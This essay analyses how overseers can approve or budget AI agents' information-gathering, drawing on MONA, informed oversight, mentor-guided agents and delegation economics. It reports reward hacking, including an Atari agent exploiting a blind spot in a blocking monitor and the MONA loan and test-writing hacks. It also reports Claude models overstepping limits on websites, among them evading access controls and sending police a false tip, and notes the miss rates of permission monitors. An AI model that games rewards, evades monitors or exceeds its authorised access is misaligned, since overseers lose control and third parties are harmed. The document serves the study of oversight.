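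Predicting the agent's behavior also gives the overseer a reason to approve the imperfect test, which was worthless at the overseer's own odds. An unsure agent would follow the test's result and be right 90% of the time, so testing is worth 80 after its cost, compared with 50 for guessing.

The overseer can approve the test without being certain that the agent is unsure. Suppose they think there is a probability *c* that the agent will guess, and that otherwise it is already set on repair A. Refusing the test is then worth 50*c* + 95(1 − *c*) and approving it is worth 90, so approval is better whenever *c* is above one in nine. The threshold is low because, by the overseer's estimates, refusing a needed test loses 40 while approving a needless one loses only 5. Suspecting doubt may not be enough if the agent has learned to fake it, and how an agent could show real doubt is a separate problem.

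Using a better predictor helps if it learns what the agent has learned. A research team that reads the logs would share the agent's doubt and approve the test, even if it imagined finishing the repair itself. There can be time for this because scoring for training can happen offline and take much longer than a live decision could. But a good predictor may forecast high rewards without explaining where they come from. In another of the MONA experiments, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on them. If the overseer used a prediction market to score the rewritten text, traders might spot a hidden clue to nationality and bet on a high reward, and the overseer would approve the hack without knowing about it.

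The last three methods judge an action by what happens after it, so approval no longer depends on the overseer's confidence in X, but they give up safety. Scoring the real result amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning, and reward hacking returned in the loan experiment when the researchers computed approval by playing the task out. A simulator also makes the test unnecessary if it is accurate enough to show whether repair A will fix this fault, because it has then already revealed the cause.

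### From permission to training

An overseer deciding whether to permit a test should compare 90 with 50, because refusing leaves the agent to guess. In training, the test's score is also compared with the score for repair A. Predicting the agent's next move doesn't lower repair A's score, because an overseer who is 95% sure of X expects repair A to be worth 95 whoever applies it.

The outcome then depends on how soon the result of a repair appears. If it is clear at once whether the fault is gone, MONA counts the result as immediate reward. Repair A earns 50 on average over many such faults, because half of them come from Y. The test earns an immediate −10 plus the overseer's estimate of what will follow. Any overseer who trusts the test expects it to lead to the right repair, worth 100, so testing earns 90 in total. The agent learns to test, and the overseer's false confidence in X does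 no harm.

The overseer has to score everything that will follow the test. Farquhar and colleagues do this in their proofs, although they also describe approval as the improvement in the agent's prospects. Suppose an overseer credits the test only with its improvement over guessing, which is 50. The test's total is then 40, and if the repairs keep their full reward, the agent learns to guess.

If a repair's success shows only weeks later, the immediate reward can't reflect it, so the overseer's estimate has to be used instead. Repair A then scores 95 and the test 90. The agent learns to apply repair A to every fault of this kind and fixes half of them. The overseer scored the actions as if the cause were known to be X, and was wrong. MONA therefore protects tests best where results come quickly, which is typical of fixing software but much less so of scientific research, where an overseer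 can stay confident in an untested answer for years.

Designers can also use versions of MONA, described by Farquhar and colleagues, that credit an action for rewards over the next few steps and rely on the overseer's approval for the rest. If that horizon includes both the test and the repair, the test gets credit for the repair whatever the overseer thinks of it, as it would under an outcome reward. But the hack in the programming experiment also took two steps, writing easy tests and then a program to pass them, so a horizon that covers the test and the repair can reward that hack too.

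### Tests that work for reasons nobody can state

Some actions reliably turn out well even though nobody can explain why. For example, a software agent might run an odd diagnostic before certain repairs, and those repairs might then succeed more often. An overseer who approves only what they understand will refuse the diagnostic. If many useful actions are like this, this overseer gives up a lot of what a capable agent could do.

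A natural reply is that the overseer can look at the diagnostic's past results. They can see that repairs go better after it without knowing why, and people trust many methods on these grounds. This is still approval in advance, because the overseer uses those results to predict the next one.

But a record is misleading if it measures success badly. Suppose an agent protects a computer network, and one of its actions happens to make the detection program miss some attacks. Reported attacks fall, so the action looks successful in the record and worth repeating. A person running the network could make the same mistake by accident. Training makes it more likely, because it tries many behaviours and keeps the ones that score well, including those that score well by making the detector miss attacks.

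I think the reply still works for the diagnostic, where someone can check later whether the repairs held. It is much weaker when the agent can influence the only sign of success, and an overseer then has good reason to refuse actions they cannot explain.

### Knowing what the agent knows

To score an action properly, an overseer may need to know everything relevant that the agent knows about it. Alignment researchers call this the informed oversight problem, and *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* describes it as a serious challenge for approval-directed agents. Many strategies may look good to the overseer. If some are actually bad, the agent may pick one of those, because the ratings give it no reason not to.

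This means that an overseer who approves testing may still get useless tests. Suppose the agent can choose between two tests, each of which takes 10 off the value of the result. One would reveal the cause of the fault, and the other checks something the agent has already read in the logs. An overseer who hasn't read the logs may score both at 90. If the agent runs the redundant test, it still has to guess, and the result is worth 40, which is less than if it had guessed straight away. To score the tests correctly, the overseer would have to know what the agent is unsure about, not just that it is unsure.

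One response is to have the agent explain each action before the overseer scores it. Farquhar and colleagues allow for this in MONA, but note that it can make single-step reward hacking more likely, since a persuasive explanation earns approval even if it is false. An honest explanation may also be incomplete, because a trained model learns some patterns across its training data that it cannot put into words.

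Christiano proposes strengthening the overseer along with the agent. In the Arbital essay, an agent advises the overseer on its own decisions, or helps to design a better overseer for its successor. Each overseer then has to judge an agent only slightly more capable than the last. Whether approval-directed agents would be as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer was, for Christiano, an open question about which he was "cautiously optimistic". The overseer needs only a summary of the logs for the two tests above, but would need far more help to evaluate an experiment in an unfamiliar branch of physics.

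Myopic training may also fail to produce a myopic agent. Drawing on Richard Ngo's 2020 argument against such training, Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a model learns to optimise for something while it carries out a task, even though its training was short-sighted. They accept that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee how the agent will behave. If developers give a model a stable character, it may pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged.

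The same point offers some hope for information gathering. Language models learn to write coherent paragraphs even though they are first trained only to predict the next word. A model could likewise keep a habit of checking things even if overseers never rewarded it for doing so, but only as long as they did not give it lower scores for checking.

### Move 37

In the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players thought was a blunder. After the game they recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because a human overseer scoring it in advance would have given it a low score. More generally, they expect MONA to achieve less reward than ordinary training, almost by definition.

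Both players in Go can see the whole board, so Move 37 gathered no information. It was good because of the play it made possible. A test is often easier to defend than such a move, because the overseer only needs to see that the result could change what the agent does next. In the repair example, one sentence is enough to explain this. The concession applies more directly to experiments that rest on a hunch, where the investigator cannot say which result would matter or why.

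Christiano's suggestion about chess offers a possible way around the limit. An overseer who would reject a strange move might still approve exploring it for a while. If the exploration goes well, the agent can return with a line of play that the overseer can follow, and the move no longer looks like a blunder. The overseer must be willing to approve looking into something unpromising, which is easier in chess, where a program can explore a line of play with very little computation, than in work that takes laboratory time.

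Even then, the agent will miss some good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues accept this in order to rule out harmful ones that an overseer would also fail to understand. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, and would rather increase monitoring for reward hacking. They think MONA is most useful when measures of success are unreliable and people cannot trust their own ability to judge what the agent does along the way.

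## The case for accepting less exploration in return for safety

In the repair example, a test can waste at most 10. Suppose instead that the test runs on a live system and might bring it down, at a loss of 10,000. Apart from that risk, the agent still expects to gain 40, so the test is worth running only if the chance of the loss is below 0.4% (40/10,000).

An overseer will struggle to establish that *p* is below 0.4%. If nobody understands the test well enough to calculate the risk, the overseer has to rely on experience, and it takes about 750 trouble-free runs to be 95% confident that *p* is that low. Doubt about *p* also counts against the test. An overseer might be 90% sure that *p* is 0.1% but think there is a 10% chance that it is 5%. The average is 0.59%, so the expected loss is 59, and the overseer should refuse the test even though it is probably worth running.

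The gain of 40 is uncertain too, because it depends on the agent's private doubt. An overseer who can check neither number has reason to refuse. On this view, approval is partly meant to block some tests. MONA involves a similar tradeoff, since its agent will miss some good strategies.

Small risks also add up. An agent that runs 1,000 tests, each with a 0.4% chance of the loss, has a 98% chance of causing it at least once. The gains balance the losses on average if each loss is only 10,000, but if the first loss ends the agent's work, no later gains can make up for it.

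### Exploring until something breaks

Much reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They study "asymptotically optimal" agents. In any environment whose probabilities a computer could in principle calculate, such an agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position.

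They prove that, with probability 1, any given event will either happen or permanently move out of reach for an agent like this. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it reached that point.

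The proof depends on the agent having to try everything again and again. Suppose the agent tries some course of action many times with poor results and then gives it up for good. It cannot rule out a world that has looked the same so far but in which one more try would bring the highest possible reward forever. To be optimal in that world too, it has to keep trying. If some course of action has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving *n* tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

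The theorem assumes that no course of action in the agent's real environment leads to near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that are optimal only on average over time.

This is an extreme standard of optimality. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. An agent that tests only when the expected benefit exceeds the risk would leave the question open too, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The result is therefore a reason not to ask an agent to explore until it can't be missing anything, in a world where some mistakes are permanent, but it isn't a reason to reject the test in the repair example.

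### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, either a person or a program that people already trust. At each step, Mentee either takes the action that looks best given its beliefs or lets the mentor choose. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose. Like Lindley, it measures learning by how much its beliefs would change, not by whether the change would improve a decision.

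They prove that Mentee's probability of handing control to the mentor falls to zero, because it has only a finite amount to learn, and that its expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. The proofs assume that Mentee initially gives some probability to the true environment and the mentor's actual way of acting, and that it gives little weight to rewards in the distant future. The proofs don't limit how long the learning takes.

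In a simulation, Mentee and three asymptotically optimal agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid with rewards in some squares and inescapable traps in others. Mentee's mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. The other three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and did better than both the mentor and the other agents.

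However, Mentee is safe only when it explores, and only if its mentor is safe. When it acts on its own beliefs, it can still cause a disaster by mistake. It would also run the test in the repair example without consulting anyone, because it accounts for what it will learn when it calculates expected reward.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent's own actions more cautious. Their agent considers the most likely possible worlds, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a set level, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those worlds. It consults a mentor when the mentor might do much better, or when every plan's worst-case expected reward is zero. Its reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and its requests for help fall to zero.

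Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if nobody describes the event to the agent or labels it as bad. For any event that has never happened, the agent can consider a world exactly like the real one, except that all reward stops once the event occurs. No evidence can rule out that world beforehand. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering it, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero reward, so the agent does something else or lets the mentor decide.

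This protection is hard to achieve. The agent must be able to represent the true environment and recognise the event, and the calculation is feasible only when the set of possible worlds is very simple. The agent may also have to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose it initially gives the true world a probability of one in 1,000 and the imagined world one in 100,000. The proof then guarantees a risk below 1% only if the agent's list covers all but one ten-millionth of its beliefs. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent starts with more confidence in the true world.

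A pessimistic agent can still choose to run tests. In the repair example, guessing has a worst case of 0 and testing has a worst case of 90, so an agent that takes both causes seriously will test if it is sure the test is harmless. A test that nobody has run before might end all reward, so the agent leaves it to the mentor. Once the mentor has run it safely, the agent can use it too.

Neither guarantee goes beyond the mentor's level. Both agents may do better than the mentor, but nothing ensures that they will discover what the mentor could not. This is a serious limitation if people want an agent because it might find things they would miss.

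A mentor who acts is also different from an overseer who approves. Cohen and colleagues think blocking dangerous actions is the better method when the overseer can recognise them, because it interferes less with the agent. But a person may act safely only because a complicated and dangerous procedure would never occur to them, and they might not see the danger if an agent proposed it.

### Blocking dangerous actions in training

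In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested blocking in three Atari games. A person watched an agent learn for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. When the agent was about to do something the researchers had defined as catastrophic, such as moving its paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. A program trained to imitate the person's decisions then took over the blocking.

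Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, blocking reduced the death rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An earlier version of the blocking program failed in that game. After 16 million frames, the agent found a place on the screen where the program did not recognise that the agent was about to die, and dying there let it replay an easy level for more points.

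Taking away points for catastrophes never completely stopped agents that were free to cause them. In Pong, this was because the agent kept forgetting what it had learned and had to repeat the mistake.

A human took 0.8 seconds to judge each frame, there were 166 frames for every attempted catastrophe, and training the blocking program required 120 catastrophes, so the human time came to a little over four hours. But an agent that had already learned to avoid the danger would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples would then take 110 days of human time. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year.

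Later researchers tried to reduce this labour, often by having the agent or a program decide when a person should step in. But *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes robot-training methods that generally still rely on an operator to watch, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. Its own method gives those tasks to a second learning agent and keeps human takeover as a fallback.

The Atari experiments give some hope that safety requires giving up little exploration, because the person blocked only catastrophes and let the agent make ordinary mistakes. The person didn't have to estimate what the agent would learn from an action, but did have to recognize harm before it happened. The researchers had chosen catastrophes that a player could avoid at the last moment. An overseer looking at a proposed database query may get no such warning.

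### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on other people's websites and servers. The models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data protected by a token or a fee, and got around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the impact of the known cases to be minimal.

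Reaching the protected data was information-gathering, and getting around the limits on fetching pages probably was too. Running commands on the server may have been, depending on what the commands were for. Submitting the form was not information-gathering. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and that it sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide.

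Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. Cohen and Hutter wanted to avoid this difficulty, since designers can't list every bad outcome in advance. The data cases are more relevant to tests. Looking something up can harm people who have no part in the task, and the agent's estimate that a test gains 40 does not include their losses. An overseer could refuse to let an agent evade a fee even without knowing how useful the data would be.

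Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This also stops harmless searches. Some evaluations had deliberately allowed access to see how Claude handled real-world tasks, so the company is giving up some information about its models. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs with incidents. Without those figures, outsiders can't do the break-even calculation for these evaluations.

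### The cost of refusing

The main objection to this caution is that an agent that cannot test will act in ignorance, which may be worse. Suppose the test is harmless, but the wrong repair brings down the system at a loss of 10,000. For an overseer who is 95% sure of cause X, applying repair A now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 10,000 = −405, while testing first is still worth 90. A cautious overseer should insist on the test here, even though they are almost sure what it will show. The case for accepting less exploration applies only to tests that are themselves dangerous.

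If both the test and the repair are dangerous, the overseer can refuse both. Stepwise approval allows this because refusing the test does not commit anyone to guessing at the repair. But the overseer also needs a safe alternative. The Atari games always had one, but a failing power station may get worse while everyone waits.

The losses from refusing tests also add up. If the agent guesses whenever it can't test, refusing 1,000 tests loses 40,000, as much as four disasters. And the 0.4% threshold is too strict when the agent can reuse what it learns. If one test would gain 40 on each of 100 repairs, it is worth running at up to a 40% chance of disaster. An overseer who considers only the current repair will miss the test's value for later ones.

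I think the best reply is that an overseer can usually reverse a refusal, for example by approving the test next month when they know more about its risks, but they can't undo a disaster. This justifies waiting when the agent loses little by waiting and someone is studying the risk, but not refusing the same test indefinitely.

### Asking first, and what can be undone

Asking the overseer is usually the least dangerous way for an agent to learn, since a question changes nothing outside the conversation. But answering takes the overseer's time, and the agent may need to ask many questions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an agent must either ask a mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often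 and still eventually avoid catastrophe about as well as the mentor.

Asking the overseer has two other limits. It can't reveal what the overseer doesn't know, such as the cause of a fault that nobody has diagnosed. And an agent asks only if it notices that it might be doing something dangerous. Saunders and colleagues point out that a program deciding when to call for a person must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

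When an agent wants to do more than ask questions, an overseer can consider whether any damage could be undone. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents letting their children risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. If a backup would limit the loss from a failed test to 200, a test that gains 40 is worth running at up to a 20% chance of failure, compared with 0.4% without the backup. Overseers can often judge whether damage is reversible without knowing how unsure the agent is. They could readily approve tests on a copy of the data and save their scrutiny for tests on the live system.

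Reversibility is a matter of degree, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) considers the total amount of irreversible damage as well as the chance of a single catastrophe. Sandboxes and spending limits can make more mistakes recoverable, but even reading can do permanent harm, because nobody can make a private record private again after an agent has passed it on. Someone also has to notice a mistake before anyone can undo it. The Philadelphia police marked the false tip as spam and did not pass it to investigators, but two months went by before anyone found out where it had come from and told them.

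## The case for approving a budget instead of each step

An overseer who has limited the damage an agent can do may not need to judge the value of each test. The overseer can approve an amount of money or time, or a set of tools, and let the agent decide which tests to run within that limit.

Suppose an agent could run any of ten tests. Two would produce a net gain of 40 each, three a net gain of 10 each and five a net loss of 30 each. The agent knows which are which, but all ten look the same to the overseer. The average test loses 4, so an overseer who judges them one at a time refuses all ten. If the overseer lets the agent run any five, the agent can choose the five good ones and gain 110.

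The risk is that the agent can't tell good tests from bad ones. Five tests chosen at random lose 20 on average. The worst five lose 150, but a random choice would pick them only once in 252 times. If the agent either knows which tests are good or picks at random, the budget is worth approving when the chance that it knows is above about 15%. If the agent either knows which tests are good or deliberately picks the worst ones, that chance has to be above about 58%.

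An overseer with doubts could start with a budget of two tests, which gains 80 if the agent uses it well and loses at most 60. If the agent always uses its whole budget, a budget of eight gains only 20 and a budget of nine loses 10. The overseer therefore needs a rough idea of how many tests are worth running, but doesn't need to know which ones.

If an overseer approves each test because the agent asked for it, an agent that would like to run all ten loses nothing by asking for all ten, and the overseer learns nothing from its requests. With a budget of five, every bad test takes the place of a good one, so even an agent that likes testing too much has a reason to pick the best. A budget also replaces the separate approvals that a five-step inquiry would otherwise need.

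The example assumes that no test can lose more than 30. If a test could bring down a live system, limiting the number of tests would not contain the damage, so the overseer would also have to limit what the agent can access.

### How much freedom to give

Economists study this arrangement as delegation. A principal, such as a firm or a funder, has authority over an agent that has better information and somewhat different aims. *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016) models an agent that divides resources between a safe task with a known payoff and an experiment that may or may not produce successes. The agent knows better than the principal how promising the experiment is, but it values successes more, so it wants to continue for longer. The principal cannot pay the agent to be honest and can only restrict what it does.

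In the simplest version, a good experiment produces successes at random times and a bad one never produces any. The longer the wait for a success, the less likely it is that the experiment is good. Each party would give up once that probability fell to

*r* / (*r* + (λ + *r*)η),

where *r* is the rate at which they discount the future, λ is how often a good experiment succeeds, and η is the net benefit of working on a good experiment, divided by the payoff from the safe task. The agent's η is higher, so its cutoff is lower.

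Suppose *r* is 0.1 a year, λ is 0.4 a year, and η is 1 for the principal and 3 for the agent. The principal would then stop at a probability of about 17% and the agent at about 6%. The table shows how many years each would wait for a first success if both started with the agent's information.

| Probability at the start that the experiment is good | Principal would stop after | Agent would stop after | Agent stops under a seven-year deadline after |
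|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 4.0 years | 6.8 years | 6.8 years |
| 90% | 9.5 years | 12.3 years | 7.0 years |

The principal can't just ask the agent for the probability, because a pessimistic agent would exaggerate it to get more time. Guo proves that the best rule is to give the agent complete freedom until a deadline and none afterward. Good news extends the deadline, and in this simple version a single success removes the deadline because it proves that the experiment is good.

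The seven-year deadline in the table is only an illustration, but it shows the pattern Guo finds. Pessimistic agents stop before the deadline but still experiment for longer than the principal would like. The most optimistic agents have to stop too early, even by the principal's standards. So a budget also cuts some inquiry short, in the cases where the agent has the best reasons to continue.

Guo's rule is time consistent, meaning the principal has no reason to change it partway through. Other deadlines work only if people believe they will be kept. Honryo (2026), in *Dynamic Screening with Stochastic Evidence*, models a decision-maker who assesses a privately informed agent as evidence arrives, and finds that setting a deadline without committing to it leaves the decision-maker worse off.

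Guo's model suits an AI agent that tests too readily, perhaps because the burden of testing falls on others. The model doesn't help with an agent that tests too little. If an agent has learned from approval rewards not to propose tests, it will leave its budget unused. Rewarding the agent for the final outcome would give it a reason to use the budget well, but would also bring back the risk of reward hacking.

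### Approving the repair instead of the test

An overseer can also leave the tests to the agent and approve only what it does with the results. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) studies a regulator who approves the project but not the experiment. In the main example, a drug company runs clinical trials, and the regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough to approve the drug. The company bears more of the cost of the trials than the regulator does, wants approval sooner, and can give up at any time.

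A regulator that runs its own trials should set a fixed threshold of evidence for approval. When a company runs the trials, a fixed threshold can make it quit after poor results, even though the regulator would like to learn more. McClellan shows that the regulator should then lower the threshold each time the evidence reaches a new low, by just enough to keep the company going. The threshold does not rise if the results improve. If the evidence gets bad enough, the regulator lets the company quit. This flexibility leads to more mistakes, because a drug approved after a long series of trials is more likely to be bad.

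The company may also know more than the regulator about how promising the drug is. In that case, the regulator may offer a fast track to companies that say they are optimistic. The fast track starts with a low threshold, but the threshold jumps up if the evidence falls to a set level. This is more likely to happen to a company that has exaggerated its optimism, so companies have less reason to exaggerate.

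In the repair example, this would mean letting the agent test freely and asking it for evidence before it applies a repair. McClellan's model suggests that asking for too much evidence can reduce testing, if testing uses up the agent's resources and the agent can give up. The model also assumes that the regulator sees every result, which McClellan thinks is realistic when companies must register trials in advance and someone can verify the outcomes. An overseer of an AI agent would need complete logs, because otherwise the agent could run many tests and report only those that favour its repair.

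### Tolerating early failure

An agent may not explore if it expects to lose its budget after the first failure. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) models a worker who can shirk, use a conventional method or try a new one in each of two periods. Suppose the conventional method works 50% of the time. The new one has a 42% chance of working at first, but if it works, its estimated chance of working again rises to 75%. A worker who tries the new method, and returns to the conventional one if it fails, can expect 1.025 successes over the two periods, compared with 1 from using the conventional method twice.

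Now suppose that the worker is fired after a failure in the first period. Starting with the new method gives 0.735 expected successes and starting with the conventional method gives 0.75, so the worker chooses the conventional method. Manso finds that the threat of dismissal can help or hurt exploration, because it also discourages shirking.

In this model, the best way to pay for exploration is to tolerate or even reward early failure and to reward later success. A worker who fails twice can earn more than one who succeeds and then fails, because early success suggests that the worker used the conventional method. Manso also finds that exploration requires timely feedback and a long-term commitment from the employer.

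### Howard Hughes investigators

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of biomedical research, runs a programme with many of these features. It appoints scientists, usually for five years, without tying the money to a particular project. Those it doesn't renew get two more years of funding while they look for other support. By contrast, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds specific projects with defined results, typically for three to five years.

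*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares how output changed for 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 and for 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still needed grants from funders such as NIH. It gives more weight to the prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the appointed scientists.

In the preferred estimates, appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers among the 1% most cited by about 96%. Appointed scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than their least-cited earlier work. They moved into newer topics, and a wider range of journals cited them.

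The gap in output opened only four or five years after appointment, so an early review based on results would have missed it. The institute's first review was lenient. About 15% of scientists lost their appointments, and recent achievements did not significantly affect who lost them. At the second review, about 28% lost their appointments, and achievements did affect the outcome.

The institute did not appoint scientists at random, and weighting can correct only for differences that researchers can measure. The blog Nintil argues that the two groups were too different for weighting to work. Before their appointment, the appointed scientists had on average 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1% as the other group, and the ratio had risen only to 2.65 by the end of their careers. Nintil also notes that fewer than 10% of NIH's standard grants run for three years or less, so the two funders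 differ less in grant length than the study suggests.

The appointed scientists also had generous research budgets, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that these scientists published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. The programme combined freedom with long terms, detailed feedback and tolerance of failure, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of letting scientists choose their own experiments. The scientists also had outstanding records when they were appointed, so the results offer some support for giving budgets to agents that have already chosen well, but not to every agent.

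Even a grant for specific projects can work as a budget if the funder doesn't enforce the plan. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two, but thought the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH funded the grant and advised Capecchi to drop the third project. He put almost all his effort into it, and within four years he had strong evidence that it worked. The next reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored the advice, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Capecchi later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended if he had failed. We are much less likely to hear about scientists who took the same gamble and lost.

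### Small grants without outside review

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave its own staff a similar freedom. From 1990 to 2006, its Small Grants for Exploratory Research programme let them award small, short grants without outside reviewers. A scientist usually talked to a staff member, then sent a proposal of a few pages. The Scientist's *New NSF Program Supports Exploratory Research* gives the example of Richard Condit, a forest biologist who had applied for an ordinary grant. NSF told him he had a great idea but rejected his application because he couldn't prove his approach would work.

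NSF made 4,972 of these awards, worth $284 million in total. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) linked more than 10% of them to transformative results, based on citations, interviews and a survey of grant holders. Wagner and Alexander had expected about 10% to have significant results and 1% spectacular ones. One award supported early work on detecting DNA with a tiny pore in a membrane, before any refereed paper had suggested sequencing DNA this way.

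Among surveyed grant holders who had submitted a regular proposal based on their results, 73% had received an award, 18% had been turned down and the rest were waiting. So a small project that reviewers never saw could produce the evidence they wanted. But the evaluation had no control group, and some of these projects might have won ordinary grants at the start. A quarter of surveyed grant holders said an important reason they used the programme was that a panel would have found their idea too risky, new, controversial or unconventional.

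Wagner and Alexander thought the success rate was too high for a programme meant to take risks, and concluded that staff were still choosing fairly safe projects. Staff were also allowed to commit 5% of NSF's funds this way, but a 2001 review found that they had used only about 0.6%.

Two successor programmes have done little to change this. According to Good Science Project, a newsletter on research funding, they accounted for less than 3% of NSF's budget even in 2020, when staff made many rapid grants for research on Covid. An earlier article in the newsletter suggests that staff feel exposed when they fund risky work without reviewers' backing. If so, permission to spend was not enough, and staff also needed to know that their superiors would accept some failures.

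### Permission prompts and sandboxes

Coding agents have recently moved from asking for approval at each step towards working within broader limits. Claude Code's automatic mode, now the default for many users, lets the agent read and search files without any check. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, because the user can review those changes later through version control. A second model checks other actions before they run, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. In the repair example, the agent could read the logs freely, but running the test would probably take a shell command, which the second model would check.

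This system checks whether each action is destructive, sends data to the wrong place or goes beyond what the user authorised. It doesn't estimate what a test is worth, so a pointless test passes as easily as a valuable one if both are harmless, and an overseer's misplaced confidence in cause X has no effect on the decision. The system is given the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

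Some information-gathering still falls outside the limits. Anthropic describes an agent that could not log in to a service and started searching configuration files for other access tokens. The check is designed to block this, because the tokens might be meant for a different task. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from the company's own staff, and wrongly let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. If wrongful blocks are independent, an agent that takes 100 harmless actions has about a 33% chance of being blocked at least once, though it can usually find another route.

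A sandbox sets limits by isolating the agent's tools from the rest of the computer and the internet. The agent can run any test inside it. But each new capability has to be configured, and Anthropic notes that anything requiring access to the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A sandbox therefore suits tests on a copy of the data, but not the investigation of a fault that appears only on the live system.

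Users who approve actions by hand rarely refuse, so refusals probably block few tests in everyday coding. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and five months later it reported 97%. Many users also avoid the prompts. By June, according to Anthropic, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

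However, the approval rates cover every kind of action, and users could approve tests less often than average. If tests made up 5% of prompts, users could refuse 60% of them and still approve 97% of all prompts.

The delay from waiting for approval can outweigh the benefit of a test, even if the user always says yes. In the repair example, the test would not be worth running if the delay cost more than 40. As Anthropic points out, users also can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps stopping to ask.

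Users reject plans far more often than single commands. A plan covers many steps, so approving one is more like approving a budget than approving a command. An overseer with limited attention may therefore do better by reviewing the plan and the limits on it than by reviewing every command.

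## The case for judging information-gathering by what it found

An agent with a budget can choose its own tests, but the budget doesn't show it which ones are worth running. An overseer could teach it this without forecasting anything, by setting the reward after seeing each result. In the repair example, nobody has to persuade the overseer who is 95% sure of cause X that the test is worth running, because the overseer can see what it was worth if it finds Y.

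A reward given after a test can't stop the test from bringing down a live system, so the overseer still needs to limit what the agent can access. Within those limits, judgments made afterwards can shape the agent's training or set its next budget.

### How a later success rewards an earlier test

Language models trained on outcomes often get a single reward at the end of a task. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks leave this reward undiscounted, so a test run long before the repair it helps loses no credit for being early.

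In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose the agent tries four times to repair a fault, and the cause is X. In two attempts it tests first and scores 90, in one it guesses repair A and scores 100, and in one it guesses repair B and scores 0. The average is 70, so the attempts with a test get a credit of 20 each, the lucky guess gets 30 and the unlucky one gets −70.

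The lucky guess gets a higher reward than the test on this fault. But when the cause is Y, repair B gets 30 and repair A gets −70. Over many faults, guessing averages −20 and testing averages 20, so the agent learns to test without anyone having to estimate how unsure it was.

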